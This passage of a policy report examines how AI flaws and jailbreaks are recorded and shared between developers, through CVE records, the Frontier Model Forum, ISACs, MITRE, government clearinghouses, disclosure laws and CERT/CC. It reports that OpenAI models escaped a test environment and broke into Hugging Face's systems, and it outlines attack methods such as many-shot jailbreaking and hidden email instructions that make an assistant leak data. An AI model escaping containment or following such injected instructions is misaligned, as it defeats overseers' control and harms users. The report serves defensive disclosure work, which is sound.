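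Counts also vary widely with the definition. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues from the security company TrendAI, counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, up 34.6% from the year before. That is more than Maugeri found in the whole period, and about 4.4% of the 48,171 CVEs that year. TrendAI sells protection for AI systems, so it has a reason to prefer a broad definition. AI flaws are a small share of the list by either count, so an engineer looking for lessons from rivals has to pick them out of tens of thousands of unrelated records.

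### More records and less detail in 2026

The CVE list was growing quickly even before AI tools became good at finding flaws. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). By mid-April 2026, CNAs were publishing an average of 174 records a day, and the analyst Jerry Gamblin expected about 70,000 records for the year.

That month Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI then both set up projects to repair important software. Epoch AI (2026) found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the announcement.

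The July forum brought together people who deal with the results, and more than 700 had registered. Some said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many were duplicates or false alarms, and polish was no longer a sign that a report was sound. Participants also said that AI helped them reproduce flaws and draft records, though for most it didn't make up for the extra work. Gamblin argued against panic, because CVE is a naming system and a longer list partly means that more organisations are reporting what they find. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who oversees the program at CISA, said in August that the program "will find a way to scale", according to OODA Loop's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*.

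Cerkovnik said in April that AI companies should be better represented in the program. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets them assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other organisations' software, for an initial six months. A person must validate each finding, and the company must supply reproducible evidence, a CWE classification and, where feasible, a proposed fix. If the software's maker isn't a CNA, the AI company can assign a number after 72 hours unless another CNA has already done so.

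Other developers should learn more from these records than from ordinary ones, because they come with a proposed repair. But the pilot helps little with flaws that AI companies find in each other's products, because a participant isn't allowed to assign a CVE number to a flaw in a product whose maker is a CNA. If Anthropic found a leak in ChatGPT, OpenAI would still decide whether to give it a number, and OpenAI's policy generally excludes server flaws.

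Most of what AI tools find hasn't reached the CVE list. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to open-source projects, which had led to 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub. Part of the gap exists because Anthropic lists identifiers only after a flaw's disclosure period has ended. Some of the reports may also be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to the projects without the outside review the rest received.

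As the number of records grew, NIST cut back its work on each one. It copies every CVE record into its National Vulnerability Database and used to add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. It added these details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to three groups (The Hacker News, 2026): flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. Other records stay in the database without the extra details unless somebody asks for them and NIST has time.

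A new AI code editor may well fall outside all three groups, which would leave scanners and rival engineers dependent on whatever the CNA wrote. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers already make it hard to tell which products an upstream flaw affects.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has provided one. This avoids some of the confusion caused by conflicting scores, such as the two very different ones for Meta's Llama Stack flaw, but it also removes an independent check on companies that rate their own flaws. Those companies don't always give the lower rating, though. Microsoft rated EchoLeak as more severe than the database did.

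### Whether separate numbers hide a recurring flaw

Under the program's rules, products that are vulnerable because they contain the same code must share a number. If they don't share code, or the CNA isn't sure, each should get its own. When a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's feature, the assignment depends on whether that feature can be used safely. If it can, each known product that uses it unsafely gets a number.

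IDEsaster seems to fall under the last rule. An editor can fetch format descriptions safely, for example by asking the user before it contacts an unfamiliar address, so each editor that fetches them unsafely has its own vulnerability. Separate CVE numbers make sense for customers, because someone who uses Cursor needs to know which version of Cursor is safe, and a fix to Roo Code won't help them.

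The same arrangement spreads what a rival developer could learn from one attack across several records. The ten CVE numbers in the table come from three attacks, but a reader who opens one editor's record won't necessarily learn that the other records exist. CNAs should explain how records relate when that helps clarify a numbering decision, and they may do this in the description or the references. No rule requires them to mention that a competitor's product has the same flaw.

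Flaws in shared code are the exception, because one CVE number can cover every affected product. This works only if someone knows the code is shared, which outside researchers had to discover in the case of ShadowMQ.

CWE links ought to reconnect the separate records, since every product with the same underlying mistake could cite the same entry. So far they do this badly for AI. In early August 2026, 19 records cited CWE-1427, the prompt injection entry, whereas Maugeri had found roughly 670 records of attacks on AI by 2025. The difference is striking, even though many of those attacks don't involve prompt injection and many of the records may be older than the entry.

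Companies may classify the same attack differently, partly because an attack like IDEsaster exploits several mistakes. One might call it prompt injection, another a missing permission check and a third unsafe handling of settings, and each could be right. A record may cite more than one CWE entry, which would help if companies did it consistently. Since August 2026, CNAs may also temporarily omit the type if they can't yet determine it.

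There is also no general AI label to search for. CWE has a category that groups AI weaknesses, but MITRE prohibits using it to classify real vulnerabilities because categories only organise entries. MITRE also acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them. Automation may not solve these classification problems soon. At the July forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University reported that language models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the exact CWE entry, and often choose the wrong entry within the right family.

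Even perfect classification would group IDEsaster with every other prompt injection, including those that make chatbots leak data or hijack email assistants. An engineer at Kiro.dev would learn more from the name IDEsaster, which leads to Marzouk's explanation and the list of affected editors. Marzouk chose the name after finding the flaws, and the CVE system has no required field for it.

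## Private exchange: the Frontier Model Forum, ISACs and government channels

Attackers can usually read a CVE record on the same day as a company's rivals. In a private exchange, companies can warn one another earlier and share details they wouldn't publish, such as the attack itself. AI developers now have several channels for this, most started since 2024, but the organisations that run them have published little about the results.

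### How an ISAC turns one report into an alert

Other industries have exchanged warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) since the late 1990s. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes an ISAC as a central hub for the owners and operators of infrastructure in a sector such as water, finance or healthcare. Members typically pay a fee and agree to rules on how to handle what they receive.

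Suppose criminals send a bank's staff emails containing hidden instructions for the bank's AI assistant, and the assistant leaks data to the criminals' server. The bank sends its ISAC a copy of an email and the server's address, and can ask to stay anonymous. The ISAC's analysts compare the bank's report with those from other members, remove anything that would identify the bank, and write an alert explaining how the attack works and what to look for. They can also share the server's address in a format that security software reads automatically, so another bank may block the server within minutes.

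ISACs commonly label their alerts with the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets out who may see them. Only direct recipients may see a red alert. They may share an amber alert with colleagues and clients who need it, and a green alert with others in their field but not with the public. A clear alert has no restrictions. A strict label protects the source but can hinder repairs, because a security manager who receives a red alert about a flaw can't show it to the engineers who would have to fix it.

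Members also talk to each other directly. The technology industry's centre, the IT-ISAC, has a technical committee and special interest groups that often discuss AI-related threats, according to its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The National Council of ISACs connects the sectors.

The ISAC model suits information about attackers better than information about recurring flaws. Every bank can block the same server, but an AI developer that hears about a rival's flaw has to work out whether its own product has it and then design a repair. Reporting is also more awkward for AI developers, because banks mostly warn each other about outsiders, while a developer that reports a jailbreak tells its competitors what is wrong with its own product. Anonymity also protects developers less, because in a group of six companies the others can often guess whose model a report describes.

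### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Leading developers were warning each other informally before they had an agreement. In April 2024 Anthropic published a technique called many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations where an assistant answers harmful questions. The more examples the prompt contains, the more likely the model is to answer a real harmful question at the end. The technique worked on several companies' models, and Anthropic had told researchers at competing companies about it before publishing. Anthropic also described a defence that checks and modifies the prompt before the model reads it, which in one test cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Rivals therefore got the cause, the attack and a possible fix together, which no public catalogue offered for the image leak.

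The Forum helped with some of these early warnings. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions briefings on several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about misuse of its models. Under the agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025, all its members may share three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
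- Threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share who the attackers may be and the technical signs of their activity.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, and the agreement limits how a member may use information from a rival. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security. For example, a member may test its own models against a jailbreak shared by a rival, use it to improve its filters, or generate training data that closes a known gap. These limits should make companies more willing to share, since competitors aren't supposed to use the information to improve their products in other ways.

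The agreement fits jailbreaks well but probably does little for the product flaws described earlier. It covers flaws in "frontier AI models", and the Forum says it deliberately kept the scope narrow to focus on the most serious risks that existing channels handle poorly. The image leak depends on which pictures a chat interface loads, IDEsaster on ordinary editor features, and ShadowMQ on how servers unpack messages. A member could reasonably argue that the image leak and IDEsaster count because they begin with prompt injection, which manipulates a model. But many of the companies that most needed to hear about IDEsaster, including the makers of Cursor and Roo Code, aren't members.

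### What is known about the Forum's results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A repository is much more useful than a single prompt because engineers can run it all against their own models to see which kinds of attack get through. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

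By May 2026 the Forum was saying that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it didn't describe any of them.

The Frontier Model Forum's page on the scheme, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three documents, from March 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. None gives the number of reports, the time recipients took to act, or the names of the contributing companies, so all six companies may share actively, or two may supply nearly everything. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2025 that details of how members implemented and used the agreement were unclear, and the later documents only partly clarify them.

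Some of this secrecy is sensible. A collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and companies would share less if they expected the details to become public. But publishing the number of reports, or the typical time between a warning and a fix, would barely help attackers. Anthropic already publishes comparable totals for the flaws it reports to open-source projects.

FAR.AI's tests, though indirect evidence, are a good reason not to assume that members have fixed the flaws they've told each other about. By July 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all belonged to the agreement for more than a year, but FAR.AI still found many universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for the other two companies' models. This doesn't show that the exchange had failed, since Gemini might have done even worse without it, and Google may have received useful warnings and given them low priority. The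 agreement doesn't oblige members to act on warnings or to explain how their own safeguards work.

SpaceXAI, whose Grok model did worst in those tests, isn't a member. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that the company, then called xAI, systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with others in the industry. NVIDIA and the Chinese developers whose open-weight models are easiest to jailbreak aren't members either.

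The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on this, and it apparently hasn't announced that the pilot has begun. Each new participant can fix its own products, but it also gains access to attacks on everyone else's, and more people can leak them. One way to limit these risks would be to tell a wide group how an attack works and what stops it, and keep the actual prompts within a smaller group. The jailbreak rating scale the Forum proposed in November (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*) might help with deciding which findings need the smaller group.

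### MITRE's incident exchange

MITRE takes reports from a much wider range of organisations. It launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024, after two years of smaller-scale sharing among contributors to ATLAS. According to MITRE (2024), anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system through a public website. MITRE then considers the reporter's organisation for membership of a trusted group, which receives anonymised data about incidents elsewhere. This gives organisations a reason to contribute.

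The reports use STIX 2.1, a standard format for describing cyberattacks, which many security programs can already read. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists details that can help others defend themselves: which AI components, system and users the incident affected, who the attacker was and how the attack was detected. With these details in separate fields, a recipient could search for every incident involving a particular model or library.

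Sharing incident reports can also reveal problems that vendors don't consider vulnerabilities. Ray, an open-source program for running AI workloads across many computers, didn't check whether people had permission to submit jobs. Colter and colleagues explain that security scans didn't flag this because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature. Attackers used it for seven months to steal data and computing power, taking machines and computing time worth an estimated $1 billion. An early report from one victim could have warned others while the dispute continued.

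MITRE developed the initiative with 16 organisations, including the financial sector's ISAC. Microsoft was the only Frontier Model Forum member among them, as it was in MITRE's later work on ATLAS. The trusted group that receives the data may include other leading developers that didn't collaborate on the project, but its membership doesn't seem to be public. If few leading developers take part, the exchange will mostly cover the experience of companies that use AI products. Those companies can describe what happened to them, but they usually can't see why a hosted model behaved as it did or how the developer fixed it.

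MITRE doesn't appear to have published how many incidents it has received or whether any recipient changed a product because of one. If anonymising a report removes the chatbot's identity, a rival developer can't tell whether its own product has the same design.

### The AI-ISAC and the alternatives to it

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC devoted to AI. It gave the task to the National Cyber Director's office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an infrastructure sector. AI companies would probably use it to share threat information and brief the government, which could then warn other businesses about problems such as vulnerabilities in AI models.

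Six months later the centre was still at the planning stage. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was going through government. He gave no launch date. Officials wanted to avoid duplicating private initiatives and to design the centre well enough that the industry wouldn't create a parallel group.

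The AI-ISAC apparently still hasn't launched. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that President Trump announced a task force in October 2026 to coordinate the government's work with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA, which is part of Homeland Security and works with many of the existing ISACs, had no visible part in it. A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group. This doesn't prove that the administration has dropped the AI-ISAC, but CISA, whose official was speaking for the project in February, seems to have less influence over AI security than it did then.

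The IT-ISAC had argued from the start that a new centre was unnecessary. In its view, AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and nobody has set up separate ISACs for phishing or malware. The government already has procedures for sending sensitive information to ISACs, and each sector's centre knows how a threat affects its own members. A new organisation would spend time and money recreating those procedures and that knowledge.

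The IT-ISAC isn't neutral, since a new centre might compete with it for members, but its argument is strong where criminals use AI to attack ordinary companies. A hospital needs much the same warning about a phishing email whether AI or a person wrote it. The argument applies much less to flaws in AI products themselves. An alert about a new jailbreak is of limited use to a hospital, and the engineers who could act on it work at a small number of developers. They need a place to exchange technical details about models, which could be a new ISAC or a special group inside the IT-ISAC. The special group would probably be quicker to set up, though developers would still have to join.

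ISACs usually serve sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure, and AI isn't one of the current 16. In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding it, with CISA as the lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the change would give AI companies access to often-free federal services, including tailored threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expected government departments to fight over which of them would lead.

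In late July 2026, companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The alliance was the kind of parallel group that Andersen had hoped to avoid. On 4 August it proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which organisations would report incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses in confidence. The alliance would notify anyone affected and point out security controls that keep failing in the same way at different members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

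As proposed, SAFE comes closest to what a developer with a recurring flaw needs. Under the draft, SAFE could publish reusable tests, detection rules and safe configurations based on the reports (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). A company that makes an editor could run such a test on its own product without seeing another company's confidential report. The draft also calls for independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings, which matters because NVIDIA helped lead the drafting.

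Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that reports of near misses would be the most valuable. If an agent tries to reach something it shouldn't and fails, there is usually no patch or CVE number, and nobody outside hears about it. He is probably right that other channels miss such cases. But a near miss is easy to misread, because the agent might also have failed on the next hundred attempts.

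The Linux Foundation, which published the proposal, argued that no widely adopted system existed for this kind of sharing. MITRE's initiative had been running for nearly two years with much the same purpose, so the claim holds only if that initiative doesn't count as widely adopted. SAFE could also struggle to gain wide adoption. The alliance had more than 120 members by early August, including Cisco, Intel and Visa, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hadn't joined. If they stay out, SAFE will lack direct reports from the companies with the most widely used models.

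### Sharing through government

In January 2025, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings together government agencies and private companies, published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook that offers companies a simpler route. The playbook explains how to voluntarily report an AI-related incident or vulnerability and lists useful details to include. CISA can combine the report with what it already knows and warn other companies, using the Traffic Light Protocol to limit who sees the warning. CISA tested the ideas in two exercises with government and industry specialists in 2024.

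A developer could use this route to warn every affected rival without contacting each one, and CISA might know of affected products that the developer didn't. But the playbook doesn't require anyone to report or fix a vulnerability. CISA doesn't seem to have published how many AI reports it has received this way. In February 2026, the agency was trying to rebuild its depleted staff.

The playbook relies partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share certain information about cyber threats with each other or with the government. The act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it about six weeks later. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), an extension passed in September 2026 keeps it in force until 11 December 2026. An image leak should fit the act's definition of a security vulnerability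 fairly easily. It is less clear whether a jailbreak does, because that may depend on whether a model's refusals count as a security control.

The largest new government channel, Gold Eagle, mainly handles software vulnerabilities found using AI, though the press calls it an "AI cyber threat" clearinghouse. The Treasury Department runs it under a June 2026 executive order, with help from CISA and the Department of Defense. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, it collects reports of these vulnerabilities and helps decide which to patch first. The White House's description doesn't mention jailbreaks or other weaknesses in AI models.

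Gold Eagle could still help developers share information about some recurring flaws. ShadowMQ was in ordinary server software, much of it open source, and Inside Privacy lists open-source partners among the groups meant to exchange information through Gold Eagle. If an AI tool found ShadowMQ's unsafe message handling in one project today, the clearinghouse could in principle have other projects scanned for it. That would be better than waiting for a security firm to notice the pattern.

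It is too early to know whether this happens. The White House said at the July launch that the system was already receiving reports, but Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) noted that the national cyber director hadn't named the AI developers involved. Experts whom Geller interviewed in August for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

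### Do mandatory reports reach other developers?

Several laws now require companies to tell an authority about serious problems. The table covers three that apply to AI developers or their products.

| Law | What companies must report | Who receives it | First deadline | What rivals may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Nothing automatically |
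| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | 24 hours | A public database entry after a fix, if the maker agrees |

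The EU code calls for the most detailed reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a report must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action. The company must update the report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final version within 60 days. A rival would learn a great deal from such a report, but the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information and trade secrets, and it does not require them to send other developers a redacted version.

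The AI Office could do so voluntarily, and it is in a good position to spot recurring flaws because it can receive reports from companies that don't share with each other. xAI signed the code's safety chapter although it is outside the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta belongs to the Forum but refused to sign. An official who saw the same root cause in two companies' reports could warn the other companies without naming either. There is no public sign that the AI Office has done this.

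California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, beginning in January 2027. The summary has to combine and anonymise the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, which is likely to include details that another developer's engineers need. A yearly report is also slow compared with the 14 days Anthropic took to fix its first image leak.

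Most of the flaws in the earlier sections would not have triggered a report, because these laws focus on harm. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a materially increased risk of catastrophe. FAR.AI's jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini took place in a test, and nobody used the answers to hurt anyone. Microsoft had no evidence of attackers using EchoLeak, so the flaw wouldn't have met the Cyber Resilience Act's test of active exploitation. Under China's rules, reports also go to the authorities, but the rules listed by the Future of Life Institute mainly concern illegal or harmful content and misuse by users.

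The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to spreading a lesson among developers. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The national team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is on sale, and the maker must also tell affected users. Once a fix is available, ENISA can add the vulnerability to a public European database. Rivals can learn from that entry roughly as they would from a CVE record, with the same drawbacks. The act covers software that companies sell for people to install, such as code editors, but not most services that people use only through a website.

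From December 2027, the same act will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. NVIDIA, for instance, would have to report a flaw it found in an open-source library inside one of its products. The maintainers could then correct the library for everyone who uses it, including NVIDIA's competitors. Projects that had copied the code into their own, as SGLang did with vLLM's, would still have to learn of the flaw on their own.

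The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from these duties. It told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting", and it warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can itself trigger a duty to report. This concern is fair for near misses and early suspicions, which may turn out to be nothing, but less persuasive for an event that already meets the legal threshold, because the company must report it whether or not it tells its rivals.

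Aviation has a system that shares safety reports with both an authority and competitors. Pilots and other staff in the US can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, publishes the reports in a searchable database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. An AI version would have to remove more than names, because a detailed account of a jailbreak can work as instructions. Analysts could publish the cause and the defence without the prompt.

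The US government may be moving towards its own rules. On 12 November the White House task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information, according to EconoTimes' account of a Reuters report. Members also discussed encouraging infrastructure operators to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. They hadn't adopted any rule or new legal protection, and the account doesn't mention a plan to share one developer's report with the others.

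## How outside researchers carry findings between developers

Rehberger himself reported the image leak to OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Developers usually learn of such shared flaws this way, from the researcher, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *FLARE-AI* compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

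Outside researchers are well placed to carry findings between developers because anyone can try every company's chatbot, while a developer's security staff mostly work on their own company's. But this depends on one person having the time and thinking to look. In *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute says that someone who spots a problem in one system generally isn't checking whether other vendors share it. Nobody has to report what they find, either.

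### One jailbreak, five companies

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets usable chemical weapons instructions from five companies' models. The table shows where the researcher could report it in August 2026, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at the AI safety non-profit MATS and has found universal jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave is at FAR.AI.

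| Developer | Where the report can go | What the researcher can expect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty programme for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction | Must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) |
| Anthropic | A similar bounty programme | Must be accepted and sign an NDA |
| Google | A "thumbs-down" button or a form for unlawful content | No place to describe the method and no promise of action |
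| Meta | Its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks | No clear route |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | Only an automated reply, in the one case Barton-Cooper describes |

Anthropic and OpenAI direct people with model problems to other channels besides their bounty programmes, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside those programmes has nowhere safe to send a weapons jailbreak. But a developer may not act on a report even if there is an address to send it to. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and got no reply.

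Company policies differ on what counts as a reportable flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the study of 264 AI vendors, found that only three of the 11 policies that mention jailbreaks accept reports of them. Ten of 14 accept prompt injection, and nine of ten accept model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model or its secrets by querying it. The study suggests that vendors accept extraction because it threatens their intellectual property. A weapons jailbreak, by contrast, mainly threatens people with no connection to the company.

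Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent fully. The first reason makes sense for ordinary security flaws, where the concern is that one customer can harm another, but not for weapons instructions, because the danger comes from the user who receives them.

The reporting forms also vary in length. Longpre and colleagues counted seven fields on OpenAI's security form, 10 to 12 on Google's and 53 on the one MITRE uses for AI incidents. Developers told them that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms identify the model only by name, so a researcher can complete five forms without giving engineers these details.

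Outside researchers also have to decide when to publish. Many security researchers give a vendor 90 days, according to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*. FIRST, an international association of security teams, recommends an embargo but no standard length. HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* allows 60 days from when HiddenLayer learns of the flaw, with a possible 30-day extension. Under that rule, a company that hears about a shared flaw on day 40 has 20 days left before any extension.

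A company that fixes the flaw quickly may want to publish, or let the researcher publish, while the others are still working on a fix. Readers can then try the attack on the products that haven't been fixed. With the image leak, Microsoft repaired Bing Chat about six weeks before Anthropic repaired Claude, and details published in between could have helped an attacker target Claude's users. Waiting for the slowest company avoids this risk but leaves every company's customers uninformed, perhaps indefinitely if one company never replies.

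### What a coordinator does

The software industry dealt with this problem by using go-betweens. The best known, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute, has taken vulnerability reports since 1988. A researcher can send CERT/CC one report, and its staff will look for other affected vendors, contact them, try to agree on a publication date and help settle disputes. They can also pass on a report without naming the researcher, which is useful if a vendor has threatened people before.

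CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out how it handles common difficulties:

- If a vendor has been silent for two weeks and an agreed publication date has passed, CERT/CC considers it unresponsive. Without an agreed date, it waits until six weeks after the vendor's last reply. The researcher may then publish, preferably after sending the vendor a copy a few days ahead.
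- If a report is outside a vendor's stated scope but the vendor can fix the flaw, the vendor should handle it as if it were in scope.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, or details have leaked, the embargo is over and everyone should publish whatever advice they have.
- If many vendors are involved, the embargo should be shorter, because each additional party makes a leak more likely.

The advice on scope would make a large difference if AI developers followed it. Google and Meta could keep jailbreaks out of their bounty programmes and still send serious reports to the engineers who work on safeguards.

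CERT/CC has tried multi-vendor disclosure of jailbreaks at least once. In early 2025, two people each reported a jailbreak that worked with almost identical wording on several companies' chatbots. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), one affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the other affected seven of the same eight. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days' notice and X had 17.

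DeepSeek is the only company whose reply appears in the notice. It said the model had made up the supposedly secret settings in the example, and that this was an ordinary jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same notice lists it among the affected services. CERT/CC recorded no statement from the other six companies, yet it wrote elsewhere in the notice that various vendors had made statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks. It didn't specify which companies did so, or how.

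The notice put eight rival products with the same weakness on one page, which separate CVE records often don't do, and explained in general terms how both jailbreaks work. But it contained no defence that another developer could copy, and CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, which gave busy engineers little reason to read further.

AI cases have proved awkward for CERT/CC. New vendors are often surprised to receive a vulnerability report, and CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* compares their reactions to the stages of grief. CERT/CC staff also say that in conversations with the AI community, it isn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. They have less trouble with ordinary software flaws in AI products. Early in 2025, CERT/CC published notices about PandasAI, a data analysis tool in which prompt injection could run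 an attacker's code, and PyTorch Lightning, a training library that unpacked data unsafely.

### Confidentiality terms that cut the link

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's most important complaint is about the NDAs. Participants in Anthropic's weapons bounty may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without the company's express consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither agreement clearly allows a participant to tell another developer that the same jailbreak works on its model.

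A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on both companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the second company after reporting it to the first. Developers rarely pass reports to each other, so the NDA can prevent the only person likely to warn the second company from doing so. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets Anthropic and OpenAI share the jailbreak themselves, but it doesn't require them to.

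Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a weapons jailbreak needs some secrecy until it is fixed, but they object that the restrictions have no end date and cover more than the dangerous details. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in their essay why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, particularly when they may not get paid. Some researchers evidently agree and publish their jailbreaks on X instead, which is worse for every developer.

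Outside researchers and developers also disagree about how severe a jailbreak is. Developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often against criteria they don't publish. They have a reason to grade low, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Although Gleave has personal contacts at many of the companies, he says they still dispute FAR.AI's severity ratings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act.

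Researchers also face legal risk, because asking a model for weapons instructions usually breaks its terms of use. Many security policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the policy. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. But if a policy excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not protect someone who tests for them.

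The programmes' published terms, which anyone can check, support the essay's argument about NDAs and scope. Its evidence on how companies respond is more limited because it comes mainly from the two authors' own dealings with them, and both would benefit if companies treated outside researchers better. The authors also suggest that companies ignore reports for fear of creating evidence for a future lawsuit. This is possible, but they don't identify a report that a company ignored for this reason, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the cause was legal fear or an overworked safety team.

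There is better evidence that developers need outsiders. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one later got the model to help with cyberattacks.

### Proposals for a shared route

In 2025 Longpre and many co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop. They wanted a standard format for reporting AI flaws, so that a researcher could write one report and send it to several companies. They also wanted developers to define what outsiders may test and to protect people who stay within those limits. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, notes that a developer's terms may forbid automated data collection, which many tests require. The group also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to route each report to every developer it concerns.

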